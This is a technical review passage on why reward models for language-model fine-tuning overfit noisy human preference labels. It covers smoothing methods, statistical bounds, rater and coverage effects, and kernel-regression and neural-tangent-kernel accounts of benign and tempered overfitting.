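Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that weights each comparison by the model's confidence in its label. Training this version could settle on the true rewards, but it performed worse and, in preliminary tests, overfitted. They concluded that long-run results may have little bearing on practice when a model has many parameters for each comparison.

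### The experiment with networks

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on language models using pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and replaced each human label with one drawn at random, using the probabilities implied by that model's scores. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels.

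The smaller models began to overfit after one to two epochs of ordinary training, whereas with iterative data smoothing, test loss fell until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues then trained a policy with 125 million parameters against each kind of reward model, using PPO and a very weak KL penalty. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models, but kept rising with those trained with smoothing. On a second dataset of Reddit summaries, ordinary training reduced test accuracy much less, but the policies trained against the two kinds of reward model still differed substantially in true reward.

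The random labels in this experiment contained no systematic bias and no disagreement between people with different tastes, yet the networks still overfitted within two epochs. Random noise in the labels is therefore enough to produce the pattern that Ouyang and colleagues found with human raters.

The experiment supports the rest of the argument less well. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary how evenly the comparisons covered the responses or train on noise-free labels, so we can't tell the effect of uneven coverage from that of noise in general. They also found that it helped to restore the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch. A run that does this can hardly get worse from one epoch to the next. If the ordinary runs didn't do it, some of the difference between the two loss curves comes from restoring checkpoints rather than from the new labels.

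The policy results are also evidence against overfitting as the cause of overoptimisation. For both methods, Zhu and colleagues trained policies using the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The ordinary reward model's checkpoint therefore came from before its validation loss began to rise, yet the policy trained on it still overoptimised. Overfitting in the strict sense can't be responsible for this, but sampling variance may be, because a reward model has errors even at its best checkpoint.

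In their preprint, they claim to pinpoint the root cause of both problems, but they acknowledge in its conclusion that bias in human preferences may also contribute. In the abstract of the conference version, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), they refer only to "potential reasons", which fits the evidence better.

### From a table to shared features

A table is a poor model of a language model in that it shares no information between options. In a typical preference dataset, almost every pair of responses appears only once. A table with a separate score for each response would fit every choice with an infinite margin but could not score a new response. A network scores responses by shared features, so how it fits a wrong label on one polite answer also depends on thousands of other comparisons that involve politeness.

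For a network, the counterpart of option 3 is a rare feature. Suppose only one answer in the dataset is in verse, and the rater preferred it. The network might learn to score verse highly, and a policy could then learn to rhyme. Or the network might raise its scores for accuracy or clarity instead. Other comparisons provide plenty of evidence about those qualities. The example applies only to features that are rare and easy for the network to pick out. Because the network uses the same parameters to score every answer, a mistake can also spread, and a high score for verse may carry over to song lyrics and slogans.

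A linear reward lies between a table and a full network. The pretrained network supplies a fixed list of d features for each response, and training learns only how much weight to give each one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied this case. If the true reward has the same linear form, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

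error ≤ C × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The error here is the root-mean-square mistake in the reward margin over the pairs in the training data. It grows with the square root of the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

Many language models with about 8 billion parameters produce hidden states of 4,096 numbers. With d = 4,096, n = 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.20. It falls to 0.10 with 400,000 comparisons and rises to 0.64 with 10,000.

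These figures still need to be multiplied by C, which standard large-sample theory suggests is about 2.3 for pairs on which 73% of raters agree. The typical margin error with 100,000 comparisons would then be 0.46. If errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate of a true margin of 1 has the wrong sign about 1.4% of the time, which lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 10,000 comparisons, the same rough formula gives a typical error of 1.4, which is larger than the true margin. Sampling variance is therefore a serious problem for a reward model with frozen features at 10,000 comparisons, but a minor one at 100,000.

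Most developers, however, train the whole network, and the 2023 paper describes holding the features fixed as a simplification. If every weight in a model with 6 billion parameters counted as a dimension, the square root would be about 245, making the bound too loose to rule anything out. Large reward models do learn from 100,000 comparisons, so the number of parameters must be the wrong measure of how easily they overfit.

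The bound also applies to an average, so errors on rare comparisons can still be large. A root-mean-square error of 0.2 allows a margin error of 20 on one comparison in 10,000, even if every other margin is perfect. A policy that searches for the highest score is likely to find that error. Zhu and colleagues proved that in some problems the policy that always picks the top-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the raters supply.

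Their remedy in that paper was pessimism, which subtracts from each score an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Under the same coverage assumption, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the bound above. There is no reliable way to compute this uncertainty for neural networks without heavy computation, so the same researchers later developed iterative data smoothing. They suggest that the KL penalty can play a similar role.

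They also found that fitting the probability of a whole ranking gives reward estimates with less variance in large samples than splitting the ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Splitting still leads to the right rewards with enough data.

### Too few raters and too many wrong labels

The bounds so far treat every comparison as an independent draw, but comparisons from the same rater share that rater's tastes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a bound that takes this into account. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. For a fixed reward model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between its loss on these comparisons and its expected loss over the whole population of users is at most

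(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))], where g = log(2/δ).

W measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same rater, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce the effect of W but not the effect of B. To illustrate the difference, we can use invented values of W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

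| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.070 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.007 |

The bound barely improves if the same 50 people make a hundred times as many judgements, but it falls to a tenth if 2,000 people make those 100,000 judgements instead. For a fixed number of judgements, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to reward models chosen by training, adding a term for how many different models the training could have produced.

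A reward model can thus overfit to its raters as well as to its comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues saw only a small drop in accuracy on new labelers, however, which suggests that the problem was modest in their data.

Barreto and colleagues tested how the number of raters affects predictions, using artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on about 61,000 pairs of texts and tested them on 500 new artificial raters. Their own method, which learns features that all raters share and then fits a new person's weights from a few examples, predicted new raters better when more raters had contributed to training. Extra raters may matter less in practice, because the artificial raters formed each opinion independently and real people's tastes overlap more.

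Random mistakes by individual labellers are easier to deal with than tastes that labellers share. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied what happens when each label flips with probability ε. They looked at direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treat the change in a response's log-probability as its reward.

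They found that the number of comparisons needed for a given level of accuracy grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong, because each wrong label cancels a right one. If 27 labels in 100 are wrong, 73 right labels minus 27 wrong ones leave a net 46, so training needs about 1/0.46², or 4.7, times as many comparisons as with clean labels. At 40% noise it needs 25 times as many. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in popular datasets such as Anthropic's are noise.

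The damage from label noise also depends on how clearly the network separates the two kinds of example. Im and Li proved that error stays close to zero up to high noise levels if the examples form two tight, distant clusters in the network's hidden states. They tested this by training Llama models on statements that express or reject a particular attitude, and flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up well for an attitude whose clusters lay far apart, but soon began to fall almost linearly towards chance for the desire to remove safety precautions, whose clusters were closer. A model with 3 billion parameters separated the clusters less well than one with 8 billion and lost more accuracy as noise increased.

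This analysis covers only early training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It therefore helps explain why noisy labels do so little harm to a model whose training stops early, but it doesn't apply to a network trained until it has fitted the flipped labels too.

### Coverage and margins together

What a comparison can teach also depends on how it connects to the others. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, no number of comparisons will reveal whether A is better than C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity that captures this for any kind of reward model. Take two reward functions that the model could represent, and divide

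average squared difference between their margins on the training comparisons

by the variance of the difference between their scores on the test responses. The connectivity is the smallest value that any two functions can produce. If two functions agree on all the training comparisons but disagree about the test responses, the connectivity is zero and the data can't tell them apart.

In a table, this is equivalent to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a network is. It is 0.0015 for the three-option example, but would be 1 if raters had spread the same 1,001 comparisons evenly over all three pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the squared error in the margins is at most a term that shrinks with more data, divided by the connectivity. By this bound, the lopsided dataset needs far more comparisons than the even one to guarantee the same accuracy.

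Accuracy depends on the size of the true margins as well, because an error of 0.5 can reverse a margin of 0.2 but not one of 2. For any threshold k, Pukdee and colleagues show that

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant and the complexity term falls as the dataset grows. Wide margins and good connectivity both raise the guaranteed accuracy, provided that the model can represent the true reward in the first place.

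Their simulations with 16 items and a small network mostly support this. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widens the narrowest margins without changing the order, raised accuracy considerably when data was scarce. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was very low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the true margins were fairly wide.

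More data doesn't remove every error, however. Pukdee and colleagues also created choices that no set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. Much of the 6.6-point error would remain even with unlimited data, because it comes from the form of the model.

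They then tried the two measures on real preference data. Using frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they trained a separate linear head on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all four heads on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses, with labels from a strong open reward model, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

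| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mainly safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (general questions) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP performs better than the two datasets that emphasise safety despite its smaller margins, and it has by far the best connectivity. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but wider margins, and it performs best. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both good connectivity and wide margins.

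Four datasets are too few to establish a rule with two variables, though, and the table doesn't fit the rule perfectly. PKU-SafeRLHF has lower connectivity and slightly smaller margins than HH-RLHF but no worse accuracy. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because its training and test pairs come from the same source. For the other three datasets, low accuracy is partly due to distribution shift.

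The margins are even harder to interpret, because the theorem concerns the margins of the true reward, while the table lists margins that the heads learned. If these are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a margin of 10 means the model predicts with 99.995% probability that one response will be preferred, yet these reward models are right about three-quarters of the time. With 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, margins that wide may reflect overfitting more than any clear preference in the data.

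## Reward learning as kernel regression

A linear head with 4,096 features can fit 1,000 comparisons exactly in infinitely many ways. Bounds on sampling variance limit the size of its errors, but they don't identify which fit training will reach or which preferences the head will get wrong. Kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to past examples, gives explicit formulas for both. It applies to reward models built on a frozen network and, in a limiting case, to networks in which every weight changes.

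### Predicting from similar examples

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / w²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and w, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and inputs several bandwidths apart have a similarity close to 0. The linear kernel, another common choice, multiplies the features of the two inputs one by one and adds up the products.

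Given n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with numerical labels y₁, …, yₙ, kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a new input x as

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

Each training example contributes in proportion to its similarity to the new input. The coefficients α solve n equations, one for each training example:

f(xᵢ) + λαᵢ = yᵢ.

The number λ is the ridge penalty. If λ is zero, the prediction equals the label on every training example, so the method interpolates. If λ is positive, the prediction misses each label by λαᵢ. The same coefficients also minimise

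Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). This quantity is large for functions that change sharply between similar inputs, so a larger ridge gives a smoother function that fits the training labels less closely.

Suppose two summaries have a similarity of 0.5 and labels of 1 and 0. With no ridge, the coefficients are 1.33 and −0.67, and the predictions match the labels exactly. With a ridge of 1, the coefficients are 0.53 and −0.13, and the predictions become 0.47 and 0.13. The ridge makes the first prediction more accurate if that summary's label was a mistake, but less accurate if the label was right.

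### From labels to comparisons

A comparison gives information only about the difference between two scores. To use comparisons, we can treat k(a, c) as the covariance between the scores of a and c, meaning how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. The ordinary rules for covariances then give the similarity between two pairs:

K((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d).

Suppose three responses A, B and C each have a similarity k of 1 to themselves and 0 to the others. The comparisons "A over B" and "A over C" then have a similarity of 1, because both raise A's score. "A over B" and "B over C" have a similarity of −1, because the first lowers B's score and the second raises it. Adding a constant to k doesn't change the similarity between comparisons, because the constant cancels out.

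With this kernel, the score of a single response is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ [k(x, chosenᵢ) − k(x, rejectedᵢ)].

When the coefficients are positive, a response scores well if it resembles responses raters chose and badly if it resembles ones they rejected.

An early form of the method appears in Chu and Ghahramani (2005), *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. Chu and Ghahramani placed such a distribution over the scores and assumed that a person prefers a to b when f(a) plus some random noise exceeds f(b) plus some random noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the probability of that choice is

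Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 × s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Bayes' rule then combines this with the observed choices to give a best estimate of each score and a measure of its uncertainty.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) showed that this model is equivalent to an ordinary Gaussian-process classifier applied to pairs, with a kernel that changes sign when the two items in a pair are swapped. Roboticists later used the same approach to learn rewards. For example, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) combined pairwise comparisons with a variant of the Gaussian kernel and chose each new question to be as informative as possible.

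All of these models give each item a single score, so they can't represent circular preferences. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) proposes a more general model of pairs that can. But reinforcement learning needs a single score for each response, so reward models usually use one too.

### A linear head as a kernel method

Suppose a developer freezes a language model and trains only the linear head. If φ(x) is the hidden state for response x and w is the head's list of weights, the score is r(x) = w · φ(x), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The corresponding kernel is k(a, c) = φ(a) · φ(c), and the similarity of two pairs becomes

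K((a, b), (c, d)) = (φ(a) − φ(b)) · (φ(c) − φ(d)).

Two comparisons are similar if the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way in both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* that kernel regression is the same as linear regression on a fixed set of features. A head trained with squared error and a penalty of λ‖w‖² therefore gives exactly the same scores as kernel ridge regression, even if the developer never computes a kernel.

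The remaining difference is the loss. Reward models use the logistic loss, which for a small reward margin m is close to a squared error with a target margin of 2:

−log σ(m) ≈ 0.193 + (m − 2)² / 8.

At a margin of 1 the exact loss is 0.313 and the approximation gives 0.318. At a margin of 3 the exact loss is 0.049, but the approximation gives 0.318 again, because squared error penalises a margin for overshooting its target. Kernel ridge regression therefore approximates a linear head well early in training, or when a strong penalty keeps the margins small, but poorly once the margins have reached 10. Kernel logistic regression, which *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) applied to pairs of items, keeps the exact loss but has no closed formula for its predictions.

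### Which preferences a kernel learns first

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out how much of a true function kernel regression learns from n examples. They split the function into uncorrelated directions, each with an eigenvalue e that measures how strongly the kernel represents it. For a frozen network, the directions are the principal components of the differences between hidden states. The first is the direction in which the two responses in a pair differ most, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the differences along it. For a general kernel, a direction is a function g that satisfies

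average over x′ of [k(x, x′) × g(x′)] = e × g(x).

Averaged over possible training sets, kernel regression learns each direction by a factor of roughly

n e / (n e + λ).

A model with a single feature shows where this comes from. If zᵢ is the difference in that feature for pair i, the weight that minimises the penalised squared error is

w = Σ zᵢyᵢ / (Σ zᵢ² + λ).

The sum of the zᵢ² is about n times the feature's variance, or n e. If the true weight is w*, the numerator averages n e w*, so the learned weight averages w* times the factor above. The penalty discourages the large weight that a feature needs if it varies little, but it barely restrains a feature that varies widely, because a small weight is enough to give that feature a large effect on the score.

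Suppose a reward model has two uncorrelated features, length with an eigenvalue of 9 and quality with an eigenvalue of 1, and people care equally about a typical difference in either. With 10 comparisons and a ridge penalty of 10, the model learns 90/100 = 0.9 of the preference for length but only 10/20 = 0.5 of the preference for quality. If response A is longer by one typical difference and response B is better by one and a half, people prefer B by 1.5 to 1. The model ranks A higher because it scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.75.

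The full formula of Canatar and colleagues replaces λ with a slightly larger number κ, which solves

κ = λ + Σ κe / (κ + n e),

with the sum running over all directions. In this example κ is 11.6 and the factors are 0.89 and 0.46, so the simple version is close enough. Their derivation relies on a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched experiments on image datasets.

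In the example, people cared somewhat about length. If they didn't, and length were uncorrelated with quality, the average learned weight on length would be zero, because shrinking a zero weight leaves it at zero. In real data, though, longer responses are often better. Suppose people care only about quality, but the two features have a correlation of 0.5. The ridge then shifts some of the credit for quality to length, because length incurs a smaller penalty for the same effect on the reward. The table shows the learned weights in both cases, for a typical difference in each feature and a fixed ridge of 10.

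| Comparisons | People value both: length | People value both: quality | People value only quality: length | People value only quality: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model in the last two columns rewards padding that no rater wanted when it is trained on 10 comparisons, and almost stops doing so with 1,000. On this account, a length bias caused by shrinkage should fade as data accumulate.

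That prediction depends on the ridge staying fixed as the dataset grows. Many formulations, including the one in Li and colleagues' review, add the penalty to the average loss instead of the total loss, which makes the ridge proportional to n. With a ridge of 1 per comparison, the factor becomes e / (e + 1), and the first row of the table holds for any number of comparisons. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues point out in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) that this convention leaves a bias that more data never removes. If a developer collects more data but keeps the same weight penalty on the average loss, the length bias will remain.

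Stopping training early acts much like a ridge penalty. If training follows the gradient of the average squared error for a time t, it learns a fraction of about 1 − exp(−e t) of each direction, where e is that direction's eigenvalue. At t = 1, the fraction is 1.00 for length and 0.63 for quality, whatever the number of comparisons, n. But with a fixed batch size and learning rate, one epoch on a larger dataset contains more steps, so t grows with n and the bias fades.

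More comparisons also can't help the reward model learn a quality that its features don't contain. If the quality's eigenvalue is zero, its factor is also zero, and Canatar and colleagues show that the missing part of the true function then acts like extra noise in the labels. More comparisons can't help either if raters choose the longer response even when it is worse. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues still undervalued shortened summaries after training on tens of thousands of comparisons, which suggests that shrinkage is at most part of the explanation for length bias.

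How fast a kernel learns therefore depends mostly on whether its strong directions match what people care about. Canatar and colleagues found that a kernel needed fewer examples to tell handwritten 0s from 1s than to tell 8s from 9s, although its eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks. The difference between 0 and 1 lay mostly along the top few directions, whereas much of the difference between 8 and 9 lay along weaker ones. By the same reasoning, a pretrained network can learn a preference for politeness from a few hundred comparisons if polite and rude responses already differ strongly in its hidden states.

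### Double descent

The learned factors describe an average over training sets. A single training set also contains noise, and adding data can temporarily make its effect worse. Canatar and colleagues solved a simple case exactly, in which all N features have the same eigenvalue. With no ridge and noise variance V, measured relative to the variance of the true scores, the expected squared error on new inputs is

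(1 − a) + V × a / (1 − a) if a is below 1, and V / (a − 1) if a is above 1,

where a = n/N is the number of examples per feature. The table gives the error for V = 0.5, along with the error when the ridge is also 0.5, in units where an input's average similarity to itself is 1. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

| Examples per feature | Error with no ridge | Error with a ridge of 0.5 |
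|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 4.60 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 5.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Without a ridge penalty, the error rises steeply as the number of examples approaches the number of features, and then falls again. With far fewer examples than features, many combinations of weights fit the labels, and training can find one with small weights. When the two numbers are nearly equal, only one combination fits every label, and its weights are usually huge. With far more examples than features, the noise averages out.

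The same peak appears when the data stay fixed and the model gets larger. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Canatar and colleagues also found a peak when they trained a Gaussian kernel on two image datasets with noisy labels. This peak came entirely from variation between training sets, and stronger regularisation reduced it.

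For a linear head with 4,096 features, this formula puts the peak at about 4,096 comparisons. At 10,000 comparisons, the number Pukdee and colleagues used, noise would still add an error of 0.69 times the noise variance if all features were equally strong. Real features differ greatly in strength, and the logistic loss moves the peak because putting every pair in the right order is easier than matching a numerical target for every margin. A developer should still be wary of concluding from one dataset size that more comparisons don't help.

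Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, argue that the ridge helps more when performance is bad than when it is already good, because it matters only for directions whose strength in the training sample is comparable to λ. In the table, likewise, the ridge removes about nine-tenths of the error near the peak but hardly changes it at ten examples per feature. Reward models normally learn from noisy comparisons and many weak features, though, so they may often need the ridge.

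### When fitting the noise does little harm

Mallinar and colleagues classify interpolation by how held-out error behaves as the number of training examples grows without limit. Interpolation is benign if the error falls to the noise variance V, the lowest value any model can reach. It is tempered if the error settles above V, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound. In classification, interpolation is catastrophic if the model does no better than guessing.

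For a kernel with no ridge, the outcome depends on how quickly the eigenvalues e₁, e₂, e₃, … shrink.

| Eigenvalues | Held-out squared error with unlimited data | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| eᵢ = 1 / (i × logᵖ i), with p above 1 | V | Benign | No well-known kernel on inputs of fixed dimension |
| eᵢ = 1 / iᵖ, with p above 1 | p × V | Tempered | Laplace kernel |
| eᵢ shrinks at least as fast as 1 / i^(log i) | Infinite | Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |

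The Laplace kernel is like the Gaussian but uses the distance instead of its square, which gives it a sharp peak at each training example. For d-dimensional inputs, its exponent p is (d + 1)/d, so interpolation adds V/d to the error, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel the error eventually diverges, but Mallinar and colleagues found that this takes more data in higher dimensions. Any fixed positive ridge makes all of these kernels benign, though they then no longer interpolate.

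Preference labels are so noisy that even tempered overfitting can noticeably reduce a reward model's accuracy. Suppose the label is 1 when the first response wins and −1 when it loses, and 73% of raters prefer the first response on every pair. The label then has a mean of 0.46 and a variance of 0.79. With p = 1.1, interpolation adds 0.08 to the squared error, so predictions typically miss the mean by 0.28. If these misses are roughly normally distributed, about 5% of predictions have the wrong sign, and accuracy drops from 73% to 71%. With p = 1.5, 23% have the wrong sign and accuracy drops to 62%.

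Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, explain why slowly shrinking eigenvalues help. An interpolating model fits the noise in its training data, and if it does so using a few strong directions, the noise distorts the score of every new response. Slowly shrinking eigenvalues let the model spread the noise over a huge number of weak directions instead. Each direction then carries a tiny amount, and a new response is unlikely to line up with any particular combination of them.

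They measure the supply of weak directions with two effective ranks. For the directions after the first k,

rₖ = (sum of their eigenvalues) / (largest of their eigenvalues),

Rₖ = (sum of their eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squared eigenvalues).

If m weak directions are equally strong, both ranks equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let k be the smallest number for which rₖ exceeds a certain constant times n. That number marks the division between strong and weak directions. Up to a constant, the noise then adds

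V × (k/n + n/Rₖ)

to the error of the interpolating solution with the smallest weights. Interpolation is benign if both terms and also r₀/n go to zero as n grows. In words, the strong directions must be few compared with the number of examples, the weak ones must be many, and the eigenvalues must have a modest total so that the weak directions don't drown out the true function.

Suppose there are 10 directions with an eigenvalue of 1, a million with an eigenvalue of 0.0001, and 10,000 training examples. Then k is 10, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.01, so fitting all the noise adds error equal to only about 1% of the noise variance, up to the constant. The weak directions also act as a ridge penalty equal to the sum of their eigenvalues, 100, even though nobody added one. The model therefore learns 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, of the signal in each strong direction.

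A linear head on a frozen network doesn't have this many spare directions. Its effective rank Rₖ can't exceed 4,096, so with 1,000 comparisons the second term is at least 0.24. With more comparisons than features, the conditions for benign overfitting can't hold. A head of this size therefore needs a penalty, early stopping or a large dataset to protect it from noise.

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) explains that theorists concentrate on the solution with the smallest weights because gradient descent starting from zero leads to it in linear regression with more features than examples. The paper also shows that when the size of the weights is measured in other ways, benign overfitting can depend on whether the data follow a normal distribution. For some training methods, then, the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether overfitting is benign.

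Small weights don't guarantee good predictions either. In the length example, they led the model to favour length over quality. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that many explanations of benign overfitting treat the "simplicity" of a low-norm model as a reason to expect accuracy, with no theorem connecting the two. Bartlett and colleagues prove a connection for linear regression, but only under conditions on the eigenvalues and the true function.

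Neural networks that interpolate seem to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues flipped some training labels at random, then trained image classifiers until they fitted every label. As the training set grew, test error levelled off above zero. Each additional percentage point of flipped labels raised this plateau by about one point. But a small network trained for a single epoch on handwritten digits approached zero test error despite the flipped labels.

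Mallinar and colleagues also trained a network to predict a constant from noisy labels. Its test loss was close to the best possible until the training loss dropped below the noise variance, and then it rose. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar rise in validation loss when they trained a reward model for more than one epoch. The similarity supports label noise as the explanation for that rise, although Mallinar and colleagues' networks were far smaller and didn't start from pretrained weights.

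An interpolating model can also avoid harm by fitting the noise with narrow spikes around the training examples. Common kernels can't do this well in a fixed number of dimensions, because they use the same width for the true function and the noise. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that a network can do it if most of its neurons start out responding only to tiny regions of the input space. The other neurons learn a smooth estimate, and the localised ones then correct it at the training points. Developers don't initialise reward models this way, so the result mainly shows that this kind of fit is possible.

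In high dimensions, some standard kernels produce these spikes without being specially designed to. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*. When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, two independent inputs are almost always nearly perpendicular. The nonlinear part of the kernel then mainly adds to each example's similarity to itself, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty. The fitted function consists of a smooth linear part, which determines the predictions at new inputs, and spikes at the training examples, which fit the noise and have no noticeable effect elsewhere.

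### Very wide networks

When developers train the whole network, its features change along with the head. The neural tangent kernel extends the kernel account to this case by approximating the network with a straight line around its starting weights θ₀:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇r(x; θ₀) lists how much the score of x would change if each weight moved slightly. These gradients serve as fixed features, and the neural tangent kernel is their product,

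k(x, x′) = ∇r(x; θ₀) · ∇r(x′; θ₀).

Two responses are similar under this kernel if changing the weights to raise one score also raises the other. For comparisons, one uses the gradients of the margins. If a gradient step of size s trains the network on the pair (a, b), whose current margin is m, then the margin of another pair (c, d) changes by about

s × σ(−m) × K((a, b), (c, d)).

With a step of 0.01, a margin of zero and a similarity of 20, the other pair's margin grows by 0.1. Training on a pair that has almost no similarity to any other changes that pair's margin but barely affects the rest, so the network can fit the pair only by memorising it.

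The one-step formula holds for any network if the step is small. For the kernel to describe all of training, the gradients must also stay nearly constant as the weights move. This happens in very wide networks with suitable random starting weights, because each weight needs to move only a tiny distance to fit the data. Li and colleagues review a proof that, for networks with one hidden layer, the difference between the trained network and the kernel's prediction shrinks to zero as the width grows, for all inputs and at every moment of training. The correspondence also holds if only the last layer changes, but with a different kernel. Canatar and colleagues list both kernels.

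This link extends the spectral results to infinitely wide networks. In common designs that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, the eigenvalues shrink at the same power-law rate as those of the Laplace kernel. Mallinar and colleagues therefore predict tempered overfitting when such networks are trained to interpolation, and benign behaviour when training is stopped early. Real reward models have finite width and can change their features during training, which a fixed kernel can't reproduce.

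### Scores far from the data

A policy may produce responses unlike any in the comparisons, and different kernels make very different predictions about them. In the earlier example, the reward model was trained only on responses of 50 to 150 words. With a Gaussian kernel on length and a bandwidth of 100 words, a 600-word response has a similarity of about 0.000000002 to the nearest training example. Every term in the formula for its score is almost zero, so the score returns to its default value. *DT-PBO* (2025) notes in its review of Gaussian-process preference learning that this default is usually zero.

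A linear kernel gives no such protection. If the model has learned to add 0.01 to the score for every word, a 600-word response scores 4.5 points more than a 150-word one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that 98.9% of raters would prefer the longer response, although no rater has seen one that long.

The Gaussian kernel's default score of zero isn't always safe. Zero lies between the scores of typical winners and losers, so a policy whose responses score below zero could gain by switching to text unlike anything in the data. A Gaussian process can guard against this because it also estimates the uncertainty of each score, which shrinks near the training examples and returns to its starting level far from them. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method could use this uncertainty to rank unfamiliar responses below familiar ones with the same estimated score.

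A linear head on a language model lies between the two kernels. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a roughly fixed size before the last layer, so the score has a maximum that depends on the size of the head's weights. That maximum may be far above any score in the training data. Until the policy reaches it, any change that brings the hidden state closer to the direction of the head's weights raises the reward.

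## Where the kernel account fails for deep networks

Kernel theory describes a linear head on a frozen language model exactly, apart from the loss, and an infinitely wide network approximately. Most developers train every weight of a network of finite width. One might still hope that such a network can fit every noisy label in its training set and predict new comparisons well anyway, as some kernel methods can. The argument for that needs four premises:

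1. The kernel stays fixed during training.
2. The kernel's eigenvalues meet the conditions for benign overfitting.
3. Training with the logistic loss leads to much the same reward as training with squared error.
4. New comparisons come from the same distribution as the training comparisons.

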